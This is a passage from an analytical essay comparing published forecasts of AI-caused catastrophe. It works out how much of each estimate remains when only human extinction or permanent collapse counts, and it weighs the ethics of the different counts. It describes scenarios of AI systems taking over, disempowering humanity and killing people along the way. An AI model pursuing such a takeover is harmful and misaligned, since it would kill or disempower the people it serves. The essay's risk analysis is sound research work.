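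### Greenblatt and Shlegeris

Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after an AI takeover at 25%, so counting only extinction reduces his 35% takeover risk to about 9%. The other 15 points of his 50% total cover outcomes such as an authoritarian takeover by people who then do terrible things with their power. He didn't say how often these end in extinction, so the total under the narrower count could be anywhere from about 9%, if they never do, to about 24%, if they always do. The lower end seems much more likely, because rulers who seize power usually want to stay alive.

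Both ends are also slightly uncertain because Greenblatt excludes takeovers from the 50% if the AI systems turn out to be reasonable. The takeover part of that total may therefore be a little less than 35 points.

The same 25% reduces Shlegeris's 35% to 9%. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimates, but they don't perfectly fit a takeover within ten years. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shlegeris argues that an AI barely capable of taking over would probably kill more people in doing so than a vastly superhuman one, because it might have to kill people to get what it wants, even if it would prefer not to. Takeovers in the next ten years seem more likely than later ones to involve these weaker AIs, so 25% could be too low.

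Counting only people who die within the ten years would lower the figure again. In Redwood Research's notes, 15 of Greenblatt's 25 points come from industrial expansion. If boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart finished after the ten years, and the other causes finished within them, roughly 8 points would remain. Shlegeris's 35% would then become about 3%. These figures are illustrative, since neither Greenblatt nor Shlegeris has estimated how long full extinction would take.

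### Bounds for the 2020 survey

The 2020 survey asked researchers to assume a catastrophe and say which scenario had occurred, so its broad total is 100%. It didn't ask how often each scenario ended in extinction. Without further assumptions, the share remaining when only extinction counts could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Estimates from other sources can narrow this a little. The survey's means were 18% for the slow takeover scenario and 16% for each of the two sudden ones, so *s* is 36% within that group. For *a*, the low assumption is 0%, meaning the slow scenario never ends in extinction, and the high one is 50%, based on the 50:50 guess in the 2021 comparison of takeover scenarios. For *b*, the low assumption is Greenblatt's 25%, and the high one is 100%, meaning everybody always dies, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

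- Low: 36% × 0 + 64% × 25% = 16%
- High: 36% × 50% + 64% × 100% = 82%

The low and high figures of 16% and 82% cover only the takeover scenarios, which made up about 49% of the total. War, misuse and "other" made up about 51%. If none of those ends in extinction, the low figure for the whole survey is 49% × 16%, or about 8%. If all of them do, the high figure is 49% × 82% plus 51%, or about 91%.

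War, misuse and "other" account for 51 of the 83 points between the two bounds. Whether people survive a sudden takeover accounts for about 24 points, and whether they survive slow erosion accounts for only 9. A better estimate of survival under slow erosion would therefore narrow the range only slightly. Knowing what respondents had in mind when they chose war, misuse or "other" would narrow it much more.

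### The Institute's forecasts

In its 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about broad and narrow outcomes over the same period, up to 2100. The concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5%, and its median for the wider set of bad outcomes was 35%, so 44% of the broad estimate remains when only extinction is counted. But the medians for the individual outcomes in the wider set add up to only 23.5%, and dividing by that total raises the share to 66%. With 11 people in the group, there is no good way to choose between these figures.

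The sceptics' remaining share is below 1% by either method, because nearly all the risk they forecast before 2100 comes from a fall in well-being that people survive. The wider set of outcomes includes temporary misery, so this is not quite a share of existential risk.

The sceptics' 30% for the next 1,000 years would make a poor denominator, because their extinction figures from this project stop at 2100.

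### Why the shares differ so much

How much of a forecaster's estimate remains under the narrower count depends more on how lethal they expect each route to be than on how they divide the risk between the two. Critch assigns 59% of the total risk to slow erosion, and his whole estimate remains because he expects everybody to die on both routes. The forecaster in the opening example assigns 50% to slow erosion, but only an eighth of that estimate remains.

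A little evidence about lethality comes from outside these surveys. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) estimated probabilities from groups of comparable past cases, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how he combined them, the average probability was about 0.03–4% that AGI causes human extinction by 2070, and 16–26% that it gains control of humanity's current resources. The highest extinction figure is a quarter of the lowest figure for control. This fits the view that most losses of control leave survivors, but AGI could control resources without causing a catastrophe, and the results depend heavily on which comparisons one accepts.

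The cut-off date can matter as much as lethality. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 6% of their median probability that a tenth of humanity would die by then. That ratio was 22% for 2050 and 25% for 2100. For superforecasters, it rose from 1% to 4% and then 18%. The broader event isn't an existential catastrophe, and ratios of medians are unreliable, but the increase makes sense. Killing everyone takes longer than killing a tenth of humanity, so an early deadline excludes a larger share of extinctions than of smaller disasters.

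Estimates also differ in how many people must die for an outcome to count. A disaster that left 100 million people alive, a little over 1% of today's population, would count towards Christiano's 20%, which requires the death of more than half of humanity. It would probably also count in Critch and Tsimerman (2025), because *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* puts scenarios that kill "all or almost all humans" in a single category. It would not count as extinction in the Institute's tournament, which required fewer than 5,000 survivors.

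Even a cutoff of 5,000 people isn't obviously right. Torres (2025) notes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to last may be as low as 150 people or as high as 40,000. A group of 10,000 survivors might therefore recover, or it might eventually die out.

Including survivable futures in a definition of doom lowers the remaining share without changing the probability of extinction, so a low share doesn't mean that a forecaster expects few deaths. The commenter who considered people disempowered unless they had the resources of a star put extinction at 15–30%, higher than the figure for Greenblatt's takeovers. But this person's broad total was more than 90%, so the remaining share is only 16–32%. Buterin's remaining share is much higher, at least 75%, although he gives extinction a lower probability.

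### Where a collapse-based figure is possible

Very few estimates can be used for the collapse-based count. It requires the probability that civilization collapses and never recovers while some people survive, which most forecasters have never estimated.

About 100% of Critch's estimate again remains, because the collapse-based count includes extinction. The Institute's concerned group gave a 20% chance of extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, which is 57% of the 35% it gave for the wider set of outcomes. For the sceptics, the remaining share is 1.6%. About 85% remains for the concerned participant who separately estimated the chance of a takeover that people survive.

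Greenblatt's comments on that project give the clearest comparison of the two narrow counts. His share was about a fifth for extinction alone and a quarter for extinction and collapse together. If both fractions are of roughly the same total, adding collapse raises his share by only five percentage points.

This can't be calculated from Christiano's figures because he didn't say how often the survivors of a disaster would rebuild. For Shlegeris, Buterin and the 2020 survey, the collapse-based figure is at least as high as the extinction-only one, but it can't be calculated more precisely.

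### The case for a narrow count

A narrow count is easier to check. Observers who disagree about other questions could still agree on whether the population had fallen below a million. Agreeing that humanity had lost most of its potential would be much harder, which is why the Institute abandoned its attempt to include dystopias. This advantage is limited, because nobody can observe a collapse for a million years and no forecaster would survive extinction to score the prediction. But a precise question at least ensures that people are forecasting the same event.

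Forecasters who use a narrow count also don't have to decide what the future ought to contain. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in 2021 that the most influential approach to existential risk combines the study of extinction with a moral outlook that most people don't share. They wanted researchers to analyse extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of different kinds of society. On this view, an estimate that counts the loss of humanity's potential is partly a forecast and partly a statement of values, and readers can't tell how much of the number comes from each.

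A strict reader of "drastic loss of potential" could include even the fairly good future that Greenblatt described in the podcast. In it, people keep control of AI, stay sane and live in countries about as democratic as France. He guessed that they would still achieve only 10–20% of the possible value, largely because they wouldn't think hard enough about how to use the resources of space. He doesn't count this future in his 50% for catastrophe. If it were the normal result of avoiding catastrophe, counting it would bring his broad total close to 100%. The share of that total remaining for extinction from takeover would then fall from 18% to about 9%, even though his forecast hadn't changed.

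Counting potential can also make an enormous risk of death look acceptable. Greenblatt gave an example with two options:

- A 5% chance of takeover, with 10% of the possible value if people avoid it: 95% × 10% = 9.5%
- An 80% chance of takeover, with 50% of the possible value if people avoid it: 20% × 50% = 10%

The second option comes out slightly ahead. Greenblatt called it a terrible trade and used it to illustrate how much the quality of the future can affect such calculations. With his 25% chance of extinction after takeover, the option would raise the risk of extinction for people alive today from about 1% to 20%. Few of them would accept that in exchange for a better use of distant galaxies, and the option would always come out worse in a count that includes only deaths.

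Nearly everyone can support counting deaths as a harm, whatever they think about the far future. Torres calls it the "consensus view" that extinction would be bad at least because of the suffering and early deaths it would cause. Even most philosophers who think the world would be better without humans accept this. Governments that have to justify costly safety measures to the public may find this argument much more useful than one about lost potential.

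A separate estimate of deaths also helps in choosing safety measures. Greenblatt points out that some measures could reduce deaths from attempted takeovers even if they didn't prevent AI systems from eventually taking over. A defence against engineered pandemics is a plausible example, since it could save billions of lives while barely changing an estimate based on humanity's lost potential.

### The potential-based reply

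Defenders of the broad count can answer that an extinction-only count leaves out some of the worst possible futures. It treats a permanent tyranny the same as a flourishing democracy, because people are alive in both. Greenblatt warns that survivors of a takeover could suffer a fate as bad as death or worse, and an extinction-only count would leave out those outcomes too.

It isn't free of moral assumptions either. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On *equivalence views*, which Torres holds, everything bad about extinction lies in the process. On *further-loss views*, the absence of humanity afterwards is also a loss, for instance because no more happy lives can exist or because nobody can finish the projects of earlier generations. If humanity went extinct without premature deaths because everyone freely chose not to have children, an equivalence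 theorist would see nothing bad in it, while the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called such a choice "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

An extinction-only count can include slow erosion while giving no weight to a war that kills 99% of people. If people in a rich, automated world gradually lost interest in having families, until the last of them died of old age, this count would treat the outcome as the complete destruction of humanity.

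Neither of Torres's two groups has much reason to prefer an extinction-only count. An equivalence theorist cares about how many people suffer and die, and sees the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying as one of degree. Many further-loss theorists care about extinction because of the future it destroys, and a permanent dystopia could destroy most of the same future. The count fits best with a narrower set of further-loss views. Hans Jonas, for example, valued the continued existence of beings who can take moral responsibility, and humans without political power could still take it.

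Expected fatalities are a better measure for people who care mainly about deaths, because the number hardly changes if a few thousand people survive. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about 50% of people on average, so a 35% chance of takeover implies expected fatalities of 17.5% of humanity, twice the extinction-only figure.

The reply also concerns what people are trying to protect. One contributor to a 2026 discussion of AI priorities thought humans would survive in most futures where AI disempowers them, with perhaps an 80% or higher chance of lasting past 2100. This person gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, but a more than 50% chance that one would meaningfully change the long-term value of civilization. On this view, AI safety is mainly about who will guide the future and hardly at all about whether there will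 be one, so even an accurate count of extinction risk alone would measure the wrong thing.

That argument depends on the assumption that AI systems would usually spare people, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute. It also won't persuade anyone who cares much more about people alive today than about the distant future. But the broad count has another advantage that depends on neither point, because it includes a catastrophe as soon as people lose the ability to prevent it.

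Critch puts the risk of extinction at 85%, and expects it to have become inevitable by 2040 in at least 68 of those 85 percentage points, with 28 from early loss of control and 40 from industrial dehumanization. In the industrial dehumanization cases, the last humans would still be alive in 2040. A count of extinctions up to that year would therefore leave out those 40 points, even though it would already be too late to prevent extinction.
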